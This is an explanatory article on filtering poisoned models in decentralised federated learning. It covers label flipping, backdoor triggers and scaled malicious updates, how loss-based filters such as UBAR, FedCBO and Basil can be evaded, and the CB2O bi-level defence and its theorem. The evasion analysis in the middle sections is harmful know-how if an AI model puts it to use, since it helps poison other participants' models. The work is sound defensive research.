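# Filtering poisoned models in decentralised learning with a robustness criterion besides validation loss

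## Training without a server, and how a poisoned model enters

Decentralised learning trains machine-learning models across many devices or organisations without a central server and without pooling their data. Each participant, or agent, trains a model on its own private data, sends the model's parameters directly to other agents, and averages the models it receives into its own. The method is an offshoot of federated learning, in which a server does the averaging. Much of the literature calls it decentralised or peer-to-peer federated learning, and calls the agents clients or nodes. Its applications include health care and autonomous driving.

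An agent that averages another agent's model into its own also takes on that model's faults. A malicious agent, meaning one that departs from the training protocol to harm the others' models, can exploit this by sending a poisoned model, which makes the models it is averaged into perform worse, either in general or on inputs the attacker chooses. Benign agents, which follow the protocol, have no server to screen models for them. They can test each model they receive on their own data and reject those with a high average error, but some poisoned models have a low average error. Several designs therefore add a second score, a robustness criterion, to catch poisoned models that pass the first test.

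Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, give three reasons for doing without the server. The server is a single target for attackers and a single point of failure, it becomes a bottleneck as the number of participants grows, and everyone has to trust it because it can alter their models at will. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants who may behave in any way.) *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) traces the averaging to a 1984 thesis by Tsitsiklis. It also notes that in gossip protocols, where agents communicate with randomly chosen peers, information still travels by other paths if some devices drop out. Privacy is a separate problem from poisoning, and the same paper warns that keeping data on local devices does not make it private, because attackers may still infer things about it from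 what agents exchange.

### One round, from the view of one agent

Picture the network as a graph in which a link joins two agents that can exchange models. At the start of a round an agent has a model, which for this purpose is a long vector of numbers. It runs some steps of gradient descent on its private data, each step nudging the numbers in the direction that lowers the error. It then sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it combines the received models, blends the combination with its own model, and begins the next round from there. With $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$ for agent $i$'s model after local training in round $t$, Fang and colleagues write the last step in this form:

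$$\theta_i^{t+1} = a\,\theta_i^{t+1/2} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{AGG}\{\theta_j^{t+1/2} : j \text{ a neighbour of } i\}$$

AGG is the rule the agent uses to combine its neighbours' models, in the simplest case a plain average, and $a$ is the weight it gives its own model. Setting $a = 1$ means training alone, but sharing models can reduce error. Fang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 agents that had ten neighbours each. The worst-performing agent misclassified 29% of test digits when all trained alone and 10% when they shared models and nobody attacked. In a large network an agent cannot download every model, so each round it downloads a sample.

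The agent receives each model's parameters in full, so it can compute how far they lie from its own and in which direction. It can also run the model on its own data and examine the outputs. It cannot inspect the data or training that produced the model. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (García Trillos, Akash and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation of why poisoning is hard to spot on this limitation. The agent also does not know how many of its neighbours are malicious or what agents elsewhere in the network send each other. A malicious agent may even send different models to different neighbours without the recipients noticing.

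Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls. Fang and colleagues assume the worst case, an attacker who knows every agent's training data, the combination rule and the whole graph, but cannot change the graph. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, give the attacker full control of a few agents, which see only the models their own neighbours send, and vary how much of the graph he knows. In their experiments, mostly on networks of 60 agents, an attacker who controlled 5% of the agents succeeded when he chose well-connected ones. They also point out that an open network is easy to join, so an attacker may not need to break into anyone's device, because he can register several identities of his own.

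From its point of entry the poison spreads through agents who mean no harm. A benign agent that has averaged in a poisoned model sends the contaminated result to its own neighbours in the next round. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe this with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Let $s_i$ be the strength of the planted behaviour in agent $i$'s model, $w_{ij}$ the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s model, $r_i$ the share of the planted behaviour that local training on clean data wears away, and $u_i$ what a malicious agent adds afresh each round. Then

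$$s_i(t+1) = (1-r_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j(t) + u_i$$

with $r_i = 0$ for malicious agents and $u_i = 0$ for benign ones. The poison moves at most one link per round and weakens with distance from its source, but it does not die out while the malicious agent keeps sending. Real networks forget planted behaviour in a less orderly way than a constant rate of decay, and Pan and Tang adopt the linear form only because it is tractable. Still, it gives the right picture of where a filter matters most, namely among the immediate neighbours of the attacker.

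### Poisoned data and poisoned parameters

A malicious agent can make a poisoned model in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its own training data and then trains roughly as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, it manipulates the parameters directly, for example by sending random numbers or by solving an optimisation problem to find a harmful model that resembles the other agents' models. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classes model poisoning as an insider attack, but data poisoning as an attack that outsiders can also carry out. If so, an agent might unknowingly send a poisoned model because someone else has tampered with its data.

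Label flipping is the simplest kind of data poisoning. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, say dogs and cats, and relabels every picture of a dog in his data as a cat, without changing the pictures. A model trained on this data classifies dogs as cats but otherwise works normally. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) considers a more serious case, serverless learning among vehicles, where the attacker flips labels so that the network fails to detect incoming attacks.

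A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored digit reader might work perfectly except that it reads any digit with a small white square in the corner as a seven. *GShield* (2025) writes the attacker's goal as $F(X+\Delta) = y_t$, where $F$ is the model, $X$ is an input, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern added to it, and $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants the model to return. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some of his training examples and labels them $y_t$.

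An attacker can easily combine the two ways of poisoning. The attackers that Syros and colleagues simulate first train on data containing a backdoor, then scale up the resulting change in parameters so that it counts for more when neighbours average it in. Using more triggered examples or a larger scaling factor makes the attack more successful but also lowers the model's accuracy on clean data. A watchful neighbour could notice that drop, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to limit both the triggered examples and the scaling.

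### Damage to all predictions, and damage to a few

Some attacks aim to make the victims' models perform poorly overall. Syros and colleagues exclude these from their study because ordinary performance measures reveal them. Attacks that aim for only particular errors are harder to detect because the model otherwise works. Examples include backdoors and label flipping with a chosen source and target class. Researchers measure how well these attacks work with the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that a benign agent's model classifies as the attacker intended.

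This attacker can do serious damage to one class while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which studies federated learning with a server, trained a model on ten kinds of picture and tested it on 500 of each, with the attacker relabelling training circles as donuts. When he relabelled only 31 of the 1,381 training circles, the final model called 0.6% of test circles donuts and was right on 97.64% of all test pictures. When three malicious participants relabelled 888 circles, the model called 12.6% of test circles donuts, but overall accuracy fell only to 96.48%. The 60 additional mistakes among the 500 circles account for about the whole drop, because they are only 1.2% of the 5,000 test pictures. The contrast was greater with a backdoor, where the model called 21.87% of the triggered pictures donuts but was still right on 97.34% of clean pictures.

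These success rates are low, and the label-flipping attack achieved little until it had relabelled most of the circles. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites a similar finding that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until it hardly matters. This is somewhat reassuring when the attacker is one of many participants, but it should not be taken as general. Fang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on pictures of clothing, with benign agents using FLTrust, a rule that ignores any model pointing away from their own. The worst error rate among benign agents was 19% both with and without the attack, but the highest attack success rate among them was 99%.

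### When benign agents differ from one another

Benign agents usually have different kinds of data, so their models can look unusual too, which makes screening harder. Two phone users write, move and take photos differently, and a clinic sees the diseases of its district. Data are heterogeneous when their distribution differs from one benign agent to another. Experimenters simulate this by dividing a standard dataset unevenly among agents. Fang and colleagues, for instance, draw 80% of each agent's digits from a single class by default, and in a harsher test they give each agent digits from only three of the ten classes.

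The differences between agents' data often have some structure. García Trillos and colleagues suppose that agents fall into clusters, whose members have similar data because they have similar backgrounds. Their experiments use images of letters and digits, upright for half of the agents and upside down for the other half. Each cluster should then arrive at its own model instead of sharing one with everyone. Agents don't announce which cluster they belong to, so they have to find the other members by testing one another's models. A benign model from another cluster will do badly on an agent's data, so it makes sense to leave it out even though it isn't an attack. A malicious agent in the same cluster is harder to filter out, because its model fits the local data well apart from the planted fault.

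### From robust averaging to testing each model

The oldest defences replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. The median rule takes the middle of the received values for each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Other rules use distances between whole models. Krum measures how far each model is from those most similar to it, and keeps only the model for which this distance is smallest. With BALANCE, which Fang and colleagues propose, an agent accepts only models within a certain distance of its own, and this limit tightens as training goes on. The trimmed mean and Krum need an estimate of how many neighbours are malicious, which an agent in a decentralised network rarely has.

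How well these rules work depends a good deal on the data. The table gives the highest error rate among benign agents in the MNIST tests of Fang and colleagues. In each attack, 4 of the 20 agents were malicious. In the Gaussian attack, the malicious agents send random noise.

| Rule for combining models | Default data, no attack | Default data, Gaussian attack | Three classes each, no attack | Three classes each, Gaussian attack | Three classes each, label flipping |
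|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 90% | 10% | 91% | 18% |
| Median | 14% | 15% | 56% | 88% | 89% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 62% |
| Krum | 10% | 10% | 46% | 49% | 49% |

With the default data, all three robust rules withstand noise that ruins the plain average. With three classes per agent, the median is worse than the plain average even without an attack, presumably because it discards what only a minority of neighbours have learned. Under label flipping, the plain average beats all three. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also argues for the mean in decentralised learning with heterogeneous data, and cites an earlier journal paper whose title describes the mean as "more robust than robust aggregators" under such attacks.

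Some screens based on distance can still work. BALANCE, for example, kept the highest error at 14% or below in all seven attacks of the three-class test. But the distance between two models' parameters is only indirect evidence of how they behave. Pan and Tang stress that a backdoored model can have parameters close to those of benign models and still behave differently.

An agent in a decentralised network can check the models it receives more directly, by testing each one on some of its own correctly labelled data before averaging. This test does not require an estimate of the number of attackers or treat a model as suspect merely for being unusual, but it can reveal only faults that the agent's own examples bring out. The obvious measure is the validation loss, the average error on these held-out examples, which immediately exposes a model made of random numbers. It is less effective against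 a model that fails only on particular inputs. García Trillos and colleagues work with 47 classes of letters and digits. If these were equally common, a model that got one class entirely wrong and the rest right would still be about 98% accurate, and a backdoored model could lose even less accuracy. The test therefore needs to measure something besides the average error.

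## Validation loss as a filter, and the poisoned models it passes

An agent that filters by validation loss uses each received model's score to decide how much of that model to average in. If $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the error of model $\theta$ on example $z$, then agent $i$, with $n$ examples, gives the model from agent $j$ the score

$$L_i(\theta_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \ell(\theta_j; z)$$

For classification, the error is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, its error on that example is 0.22. If the probability is 4%, the error is 3.22.

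The agent can use these scores to set a cut-off and reject every model above it, or to compute weights that shrink as the loss grows. The designs below, which date from 2020 to 2023, before FedCB2O, use a cut-off, weights or both. Strictly, a validation loss needs examples that the agent has kept out of training, but most of these designs, including UBAR and DeFTA, use training examples to avoid splitting a small dataset. The agent's own model has an advantage on examples it has already trained on, so comparing other models with it probably sets a somewhat stricter standard for them.

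### Cut-offs and weights

In Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the rule is called UBAR and has two stages. The agent first measures how far each neighbour's parameters lie from its own and shortlists the closest ones, up to the share of neighbours it believes to be benign. It then runs the shortlisted models on the batch of training examples it drew for that round, keeps those that satisfy

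$$L_i(\theta_j) \le L_i(\theta_i)$$

and averages them with equal weights. The distance screen is cheap but an attacker can get past it with a harmful model close to the benign ones. The loss test is there to catch such models, and the shortlist saves the agent from having to test everyone. If no model passes, the agent takes the shortlisted one with the lowest loss. UBAR therefore never turns everybody away, even when the whole shortlist is malicious.

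Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 30 benign agents and added enough malicious ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network. Some attackers sent random noise, some reversed the sign of their parameters, and some used other agents' models to design a harmful one that was hard to tell apart from them. UBAR trained a working model at every benign agent in every case. With half the network malicious, the four rules they compared it with, including versions of Krum and the median, all failed against the reversed signs and the designed models. UBAR took 0.55 seconds per round to combine models, against 4.36 for Krum. But all three attacks aim to ruin the whole model. The experiments did not include label flipping or backdoors, and every agent drew its data from the same distribution.

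Inverse-loss weighting comes from multi-task learning, where each agent wants a model for its own task and the tasks are related. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning*, start from the weights that would bring the combined model closest to the agent's ideal model. The agent doesn't know its ideal model. If the loss is strongly convex, however, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, then a model with a low loss cannot be far from the ideal one. So they replace the unknown distance with the loss, and after some approximation the best weights turn out to be proportional to $1/L_i(\theta_j)$. They add the same cut-off as UBAR:

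$$a_{ij} = \frac{1/L_i(\theta_j)}{\sum_{k} 1/L_i(\theta_k)} \ \text{ if } L_i(\theta_j) \le L_i(\theta_i), \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The sum includes only the models that pass. The agent's own model always passes, so an agent whose neighbours are all attackers can fall back on it. In practice, the agent keeps a running average of each neighbour's loss to reduce the noise from individual batches.

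Li and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, averaging with these weights never raises an agent's expected loss, however many of its neighbours are malicious. They tested the rule on locating targets from sensor readings, recognising human activities from phone data, and classifying digits, with attackers that sent random values. The digit classifiers were neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. In the extreme case, where 29 of the 30 agents in the activity task were malicious, the one benign agent did as well as if it had trained alone.

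DeFTA, from Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *DeFTA*, does not score each model separately. An agent samples a few peers, averages their models, trains, and compares its training loss with that of the previous round. If $p_{ij}$ is the averaging weight of peer $j$, the agent updates a trust score $c_{ij}$ for every peer it sampled:

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij} - p_{ij}\,\bigl(L_i^{t} - L_i^{t-1}\bigr)$$

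The agent raises the scores of the peers it sampled in a round if the loss falls and lowers them if the loss rises, and it samples peers with higher scores more often. It also keeps a backup of its best model in case a single bad average ruins the current one. The scores of all peers sampled in the same round rise or fall together, so the agent needs many rounds with different samples to distinguish them. Training loss normally falls anyway, so a malicious peer gains trust as long as its model does not push the loss up.

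Zhou and colleagues tested 20 benign agents alongside up to 40 malicious ones that sent models with random noise added. Without the trust scores, one attacker reduced digit classification accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing. With them, average accuracy was 96.8% against one attacker and 91.0% against forty. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the accuracy of a small network fell from 52.9% with one attacker to 23.4% with forty. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that even forty attackers cannot disturb training.

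FedCBO, by Carrillo, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *FedCBO*, has no cut-off. An agent computes a consensus point, the weighted average of received models towards which it moves its own model:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_j \theta_j\, e^{-\alpha L_i(\theta_j)}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha L_i(\theta_j)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights fall. With $\alpha = 10$, the value used in the experiment, an extra loss of 0.1 cuts a model's weight to 37%. Each time the agent downloads a peer's model, it adds the difference between its own loss and the peer's to a running record for that peer. It uses these records to choose most of its later downloads and picks the rest at random. With the experiment's step sizes, the agent replaces its own model entirely with the consensus point, including any poison in that average.

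Carrillo and colleagues tested whether agents using FedCBO could find others with similar data. They divided MNIST digits among 1,200 agents. Each agent had 200 images, all rotated by the same angle, one of four. Agents that trained alone reached 81.27% accuracy, and agents using FedCBO reached 96.51%. The FedCBO agents mostly downloaded models from agents with the same rotation, although they were not given the groupings. This is good evidence that a loss can pick out peers with similar data, but the experiment included no malicious peers, and García Trillos and colleagues later found FedCBO vulnerable to label flipping.

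### How a fault in one class disappears in the average

García Trillos and colleagues object to loss filters because a model trained on flipped labels can pass them. A little algebra shows when this happens.

Let $\pi_c$ be the share of the receiving agent's examples that belong to class $c$, and let $L_c$ be the class-wise loss, the average error on those examples alone. The validation loss is then a weighted sum:

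$$L(\theta) = \sum_c \pi_c\, L_c(\theta)$$

Now compare a benign model $\theta_b$ with a poisoned model $\theta_p$ whose fault is in the source class $s$. Write $D = L_s(\theta_p) - L_s(\theta_b)$ for the extra loss in the source class, and $g_c = L_c(\theta_b) - L_c(\theta_p)$ for the amount by which the poisoned model is better in another class $c$. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

$$L(\theta_p) - L(\theta_b) = \pi_s D - \sum_{c \ne s} \pi_c\, g_c$$

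The poisoned model scores at least as well as the benign one exactly when $\pi_s D \le \sum_{c \ne s} \pi_c g_c$. If there are $K$ equally common classes and the poisoned model is better by the same amount $g$ in each of the others, this becomes

$$D \le (K-1)\,g$$

The more classes there are, the smaller the gain the attacker needs.

In the earlier example of 47 equally common classes of letters and digits, suppose the poisoned model's loss in the source class is 3.0 higher than a benign model's. This is a large error, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 4% instead of 80%, but it raises the average loss by only 3.0/47, or 0.064. To cancel that increase, the poisoned model's loss has to be 3.0/46, or about 0.065, lower in each of the other 46 classes. This is equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of 85% instead of 80%.

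The table shows the poisoned model's weight in this example as a percentage of the benign model's under three of the rules. The calculations assume that the benign model has an average loss of 0.30 and the poisoned one 0.364, and that both have passed UBAR's distance screen.

| Rule | No gain elsewhere, agent's own loss 0.40 | No gain elsewhere, agent's own loss 0.33 | Gain of 0.065 in each other class, either own loss |
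|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Inverse loss with cut-off | 82% | 0% | 100% |
| FedCBO, $\alpha = 10$ | 53% | 53% | 100% |

The cut-offs work here only if the agent's own model is better than the poisoned one. An agent with a weak model, which has the most to gain from its peers, accepts the poisoned model. FedCBO's weights do not depend on the agent's own loss, but they give the poisoned model 53% of a benign model's weight, since $e^{-0.64}$ is about 0.53.

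The attacker also has some choice over $D$. Cross-entropy is very high for confident mistakes, so a model that gives the correct label in the source class a probability of 0.1% raises the average loss by 0.14 and keeps only 24% of a benign model's weight under FedCBO. But a model misclassifies an example whenever it gives the target class a higher probability than the correct one. A model that gives them 51% and 49% gets every source-class example wrong, but it raises the average loss by just 0.01 and keeps 90% of a benign model's weight. Averaging with benign models corrects such a mild fault more easily, so the attacker would probably aim for something in between.

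The filter works much better with ten classes. The same fault of 3.0 raises the average loss by only 0.30, but the weight FedCBO assigns the model drops to 5%. To offset the fault, the attacker would need a gain of 0.33 in each of the other nine classes, for example by raising the probability of the correct label from 60% to 84%. That would be difficult if the benign models are reasonably good.

The make-up of the receiving agent's data matters as much as the number of classes. An agent with 80% of its examples in the source class would see its average loss rise by 2.4, which is easy to notice, while an agent with no examples of that class would see no rise. A small test batch can also lack examples of the source class by chance. UBAR's batches of 256 would contain five or six examples of each of 47 classes on average, but about a quarter of batches of 64 would contain none of a given class.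 A backdoor is even harder to find this way because the agent's clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor need not raise any of the class-wise losses.

### Why more data gives the attacker his margin

To get the gain in the other classes, the attacker can simply collect more data than his neighbours, flip the labels of one class and train normally on everything else, since models generally improve with more training data. With 47 equal classes, 46/47 of his data are still correctly labelled and improve his model in the classes where he needs the margin. In the digit experiment of Carrillo and colleagues, agents with 200 images each gained 15 percentage points of accuracy when they could draw on other agents' training. This gives some idea of how far an agent with little data can be outperformed, although benign agents that already cooperate would be harder to beat. But the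 attacker also benefits from cooperation, because he receives the benign agents' models and can train from those.

A loss filter is meant to favour agents with more data, since they have the most useful models to share. In the activity task of Li and colleagues, ten of the thirty people had about a tenth as much training data as the others. Across their experiments, agents with poor models gained from neighbours with better ones, which is a good reason to use loss-based weights among honest agents. But these weights depend only on the loss, so a neighbour that has a lot of data and flips the labels of one class gets the same preference as an honest one.

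Their theorem allows this. It guarantees that an agent's expected loss, averaged over all its data, is no higher after model averaging than before. An agent that takes in the poisoned model from the example can still meet this condition, because lower errors in 46 classes can outweigh a much higher error in one. The guarantee holds for any number of malicious neighbours, but it covers only $L$, and an attacker can cause one letter to be misread without raising $L$.

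### What a stricter threshold buys

Loss filters are still useful. In the experiments above, they stopped random noise and other broad damage, sometimes with attackers in the majority, without any assumptions about how the attack worked. They also restrict an attacker who targets one class, because he has to supply a model that performs well on nearly all the others. Reducing a poisoned model's weight helps even when the filter doesn't remove it. In the 47-class example without a gain elsewhere, FedCBO's weights cut the share of one poisoned model among ten from 10% under plain averaging to 5.5%, and the combined share of four from 40% to 26%.

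A defender can also make the filter stricter. Raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 50 would cut the poisoned model's weight in that example from 53% of a benign model's to 4%, and a cut-off set below the agent's own loss would have a similar effect. But a stricter filter also down-weights or excludes honest peers with slightly weaker models. For example, a benign agent with less data might have a model that gives the correct label a probability of 75% in every class, compared with 80% for a stronger model. Its average loss would be 0.064 higher, the same increase as for the model that fails on a whole class, so a rule based on $L$ alone cannot distinguish the two models.

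Rejecting weak peers does harm when data are heterogeneous, because a benign model trained on different data also looks weak. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that DeFTA cuts links between benign agents whose data differ notably, and advise choosing peers with similar data from the start. Guo and colleagues leave heterogeneous data to future work. Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr (2021), in *Basil*, report that UBAR failed completely on CIFAR-10 when data were heterogeneous and attackers sent noise, although it handled that kind of attack well when data were alike. They were promoting a competing design, but the result is plausible, because an agent with narrow data soon fits them well, and after that few benign models from elsewhere can match its loss.

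Basil, designed by Elkordy and colleagues, is about as strict as a loss filter can be, because each agent keeps only one model. The agents form a ring and train in turn. Each agent tests the models it has received from those before it on its own data and continues training from the one with the lowest loss. When all agents had similar data and attackers sent noise, Basil was about 16 percentage points more accurate than UBAR on CIFAR-10. For heterogeneous data, Elkordy and colleagues had agents anonymously share 5% of their data with one another, which not every application would allow. Keeping only the best model is an excellent defence against noise, because noise never has the lowest loss. But if an attacker trains on plenty of data with the labels of one class flipped, and the resulting model has the lowest loss, the agent discards every benign model and continues from the poisoned one.

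## The bi-level formulation and what its convergence theorem proves

An agent that gives each model two scores needs a rule for combining them. García Trillos and colleagues put the validation loss $L$ first. The robustness criterion $G$, which is lower for better models, only decides between models that already have the lowest $L$. They write this as a bi-level problem:

$$\theta^*_{\text{good}} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} G(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta)$$

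$\Theta$ is the set of models that reach the lowest possible loss, and the target $\theta^*_{\text{good}}$ is the member of $\Theta$ with the lowest $G$, so a model with a higher loss is excluded however low its $G$. $G$ affects the choice only if $\Theta$ has more than one member, but large models can usually fit the same data in many ways.

Problems of this form also come up when people want the fairest or sparsest of several equally accurate models. García Trillos, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a general method for them, consensus-based bi-level optimisation (CB2O). In December 2024, García Trillos and colleagues built a learning algorithm, FedCB2O, on this method. They also analysed how CB2O copes with malicious agents, and their convergence theorem is about CB2O itself.

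### Priority instead of a weighted sum

Suppose an agent has received five models. A is poisoned, B and C are good benign models, and D and E are weak ones.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss $L$ | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Robustness criterion $G$ | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The solution to the exact bi-level problem is A, because A has the lowest loss of the five. García Trillos and colleagues therefore add that in practice $\Theta$ should contain approximate minimisers. A, B and C then count as equally good on $L$, and B is chosen because it has the best value of $G$ among them. The approximation also matters for security. A model trained on flipped labels would not normally belong to the exact $\Theta$, since a model that also got the flipped class right would have a lower loss. The danger comes from models that nearly minimise $L$, so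 the second test can help only if the first allows small differences in loss.

An alternative is to minimise a weighted sum, $\chi L + G$, where $\chi$ sets how much the loss counts. In the example, B has the lowest sum for any $\chi$ between about 0.17 and 190. Below that range the agent would choose E, which is nearly useless, and above it the agent would choose A. The range is wide because A does so badly on $G$. If A's criterion were 0.3 instead of 2.0, the agent would choose A from $\chi = 20$ upwards, and it does not know the scores of future models when it sets $\chi$. According to García Trillos and colleagues, this tuning is especially hard when $L$ and $G$ are nonconvex, meaning that they can have several separate minima, as is typical of neural networks. Some methods adjust $\chi$ as they run, but they work reliably only for convex problems.

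A weighted sum also depends on the units of $L$. Suppose $\chi = 1$ and the agent adds up the errors on 500 examples instead of averaging them. The loss then counts 500 times as much, and A is selected even though the models have not changed. The bi-level problem does not depend on the units, because multiplying $L$ by a positive constant, or applying any other increasing function to it, leaves $\Theta$ unchanged.

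A third option is to accept or reject each model on both scores. The agent would then need a threshold for $G$, which requires knowing roughly what value a benign model should have. CB2O has a cut-off only for $L$, set by rank rather than at a fixed value. It then uses $G$ to adjust the weights of the remaining models gradually, so a benign model with a slightly worse $G$ still contributes.

### Selecting on loss, then weighting by the criterion

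CB2O puts these ideas into the way an agent computes its consensus point. The agent first ranks the $N$ models by $L$ and keeps the best fraction $\beta$ of them, rounding $\beta N$ up to a whole number. Call the set of kept models $Q$. The agent then averages the models in $Q$ with weights that depend only on $G$:

$$m = \frac{\sum_{j \in Q} \theta_j\, e^{-\alpha G(\theta_j)}}{\sum_{j \in Q} e^{-\alpha G(\theta_j)}}$$

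FedCBO, the earlier rule of Carrillo and colleagues, has the same form but puts $L$ in the exponent and has no selection step. The table compares the weights for the five models, with $\alpha = 10$ throughout. A dash means the agent has discarded the model.

| Rule | A (poisoned) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from $L$ alone, as in FedCBO | 36% | 33% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Weights from $G$ alone | 0% | 20% | 7% | 20% | 53% |
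| Two steps, $\beta = 0.6$ | 0% | 73% | 27% | – | – |
| Two steps, $\beta = 0.8$ | 0% | 42% | 16% | 42% | – |
| Two steps, $\beta = 0.2$ | 100% | – | – | – | – |

Neither score works by itself. With $L$ alone, the poisoned model gets the largest weight, and with $G$ alone, more than half the weight goes to a model that is robust but performs its task poorly. With $\beta = 0.6$, the agent keeps A, B and C. A's criterion is 1.9 higher than B's, so A's weight is smaller than B's by a factor of $e^{19}$, or about 180 million.

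The selection is sensitive to $\beta$. At 0.8, D is selected and gets as much weight as B, although D's loss is almost twice B's, because $L$ no longer affects a model's weight once it has passed. At 0.2, the agent keeps only the model with the lowest loss, which is the poisoned one, so there is no other model to compare it with on $G$.

The constant $\alpha$ controls how closely the average follows the best model in $Q$. Raising it from 10 to 50 would reduce C's share from 27% to less than 1%. By the Laplace principle, the consensus point approaches the model in $Q$ with the lowest $G$ as $\alpha$ grows without limit. A very high $\alpha$ therefore loses most of the benefit of averaging and makes the result sensitive to small errors in $G$. Rescaling $G$ has the same effect as rescaling $\alpha$, so CB2O depends on the units of $G$, though not on those of $L$.

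García Trillos and colleagues point out in a footnote that an average of models with low losses may not have a low loss. If B and C lay in separate valleys of the loss, a mixture of 73% and 27% could land on the ridge between them. The theory avoids this by assuming that a single model in $\Theta$ is clearly best on $G$ and by making $\alpha$ large enough that the average is close to that model.

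### How the agents move, with attackers among them

In CB2O, the agents compute the consensus point again and again and keep moving towards it. For a benign agent $i$ the rule is

$$d\theta_i = -\lambda\,(\theta_i - m)\,dt + \sigma\,\lVert \theta_i - m \rVert\, dB_i$$

The first term pulls the agent's model towards the consensus point at rate $\lambda$. The second adds random noise through the Brownian motion $B_i$, so that the agents explore the space around them. The noise is proportional to an agent's distance from the consensus point, so it fades as the agents come to agree. This rule includes no training on local data, which FedCB2O adds through gradient descent. García Trillos and colleagues argue that their convergence result for CB2O without attackers extends to a version with a gradient term if the gradient of $L$ varies smoothly.

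García Trillos and colleagues let malicious agents move in any direction and with any amount of noise at each moment, requiring only that the distribution of their models change continuously and not spread out too far. The malicious agents can therefore know everything about the benign agents, coordinate with one another and change tactics during training. A benign agent cannot tell which agents are malicious, so it includes their models in the ranking and the average like everyone else's.

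### What Theorem 2.2 guarantees

Let $w_b$ and $w_m$ be the shares of benign and malicious agents, and let $D(t)$ be the average squared distance between the benign agents' models and the target at time $t$. Theorem 2.2 of the December 2024 paper covers models with $d$ parameters and requires the noise to be weak enough that $2\lambda > d\sigma^2$. For any accuracy the defender wants, there are then a sufficiently small $\beta$ and a sufficiently large $\alpha$ such that

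$$D(t) \le D(0)\, e^{-(1-\vartheta)(2\lambda - d\sigma^2)\,t}$$

until the benign agents have reached that accuracy. The constant $\vartheta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the defender picks, and a smaller value gives a faster guaranteed rate but may require a larger $\alpha$. If the rate in the exponent is 0.5, for instance, the average squared distance falls by a factor of 100 in at most 9.2 units of time. The theorem does not cover what happens after the agents reach the chosen accuracy, and a higher accuracy may need new values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

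Theorem 2.2 guarantees that the benign agents reach a model that is good on both $L$ and the robustness criterion, even when the functions are nonconvex. This is much stronger than the guarantee Li and colleagues proved for inverse-loss weights, which needs strongly convex losses and concerns only $L$.

The proof rests on one observation. The benign agents get closer to the target as long as the consensus point is much closer to it than they are. So García Trillos and colleagues have to bound the error of the consensus point, and they do it in three steps:

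1. They choose $\beta$ smaller than the share of all agents who are both benign and near the target. The cut-off then lies close to the lowest possible loss, and every model in the selection lies near some member of $\Theta$.
2. They relax the cut-off by a small slack $\delta_q$, which ensures that the selection always includes the models very close to the target.
3. They make $\alpha$ so large that everything else in the selection has a negligible weight.

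After the second step, the malicious agents can shift the consensus point by at most

$$\frac{2\,w_m}{w_b}\cdot\frac{R\,e^{-\alpha u}}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of benign agents already close to the target, $R$ is a distance beyond which $G$ has to grow, and $u$ is at most a quarter of the margin by which the target beats other low-loss models on $G$. Because $\alpha$ is in the exponent, it has to rise only with the logarithm of $w_m/w_b$ to offset more attackers. If the malicious share goes from 10% to 90%, the ratio rises 81-fold, but raising $\alpha$ by $4.4/u$ compensates. The permitted $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to the benign share, in this case to a ninth of its earlier value.

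The bound also implies that the best attack uses models with a loss low enough to pass the selection, since models that fail it have no influence. Among the models that pass, the most harmful are far from the target, but not so far that the growth of $G$ removes their weight. García Trillos and colleagues say that label flipping fits this description. The defender can still make the damage from even the best attack as small as they want by choosing a large enough $\alpha$.

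### Why benign agents need no majority

The theorem holds for any positive share of benign agents, even 1%. Rules such as the median fail when most of the received models are malicious, because they use those models to define what is normal. In CB2O, a benign agent judges every model with its own $L$ and $G$, which attackers cannot change by being numerous. Having more attackers can only fill more of the selection with malicious models or raise the combined weight of many models that each have a small weight.

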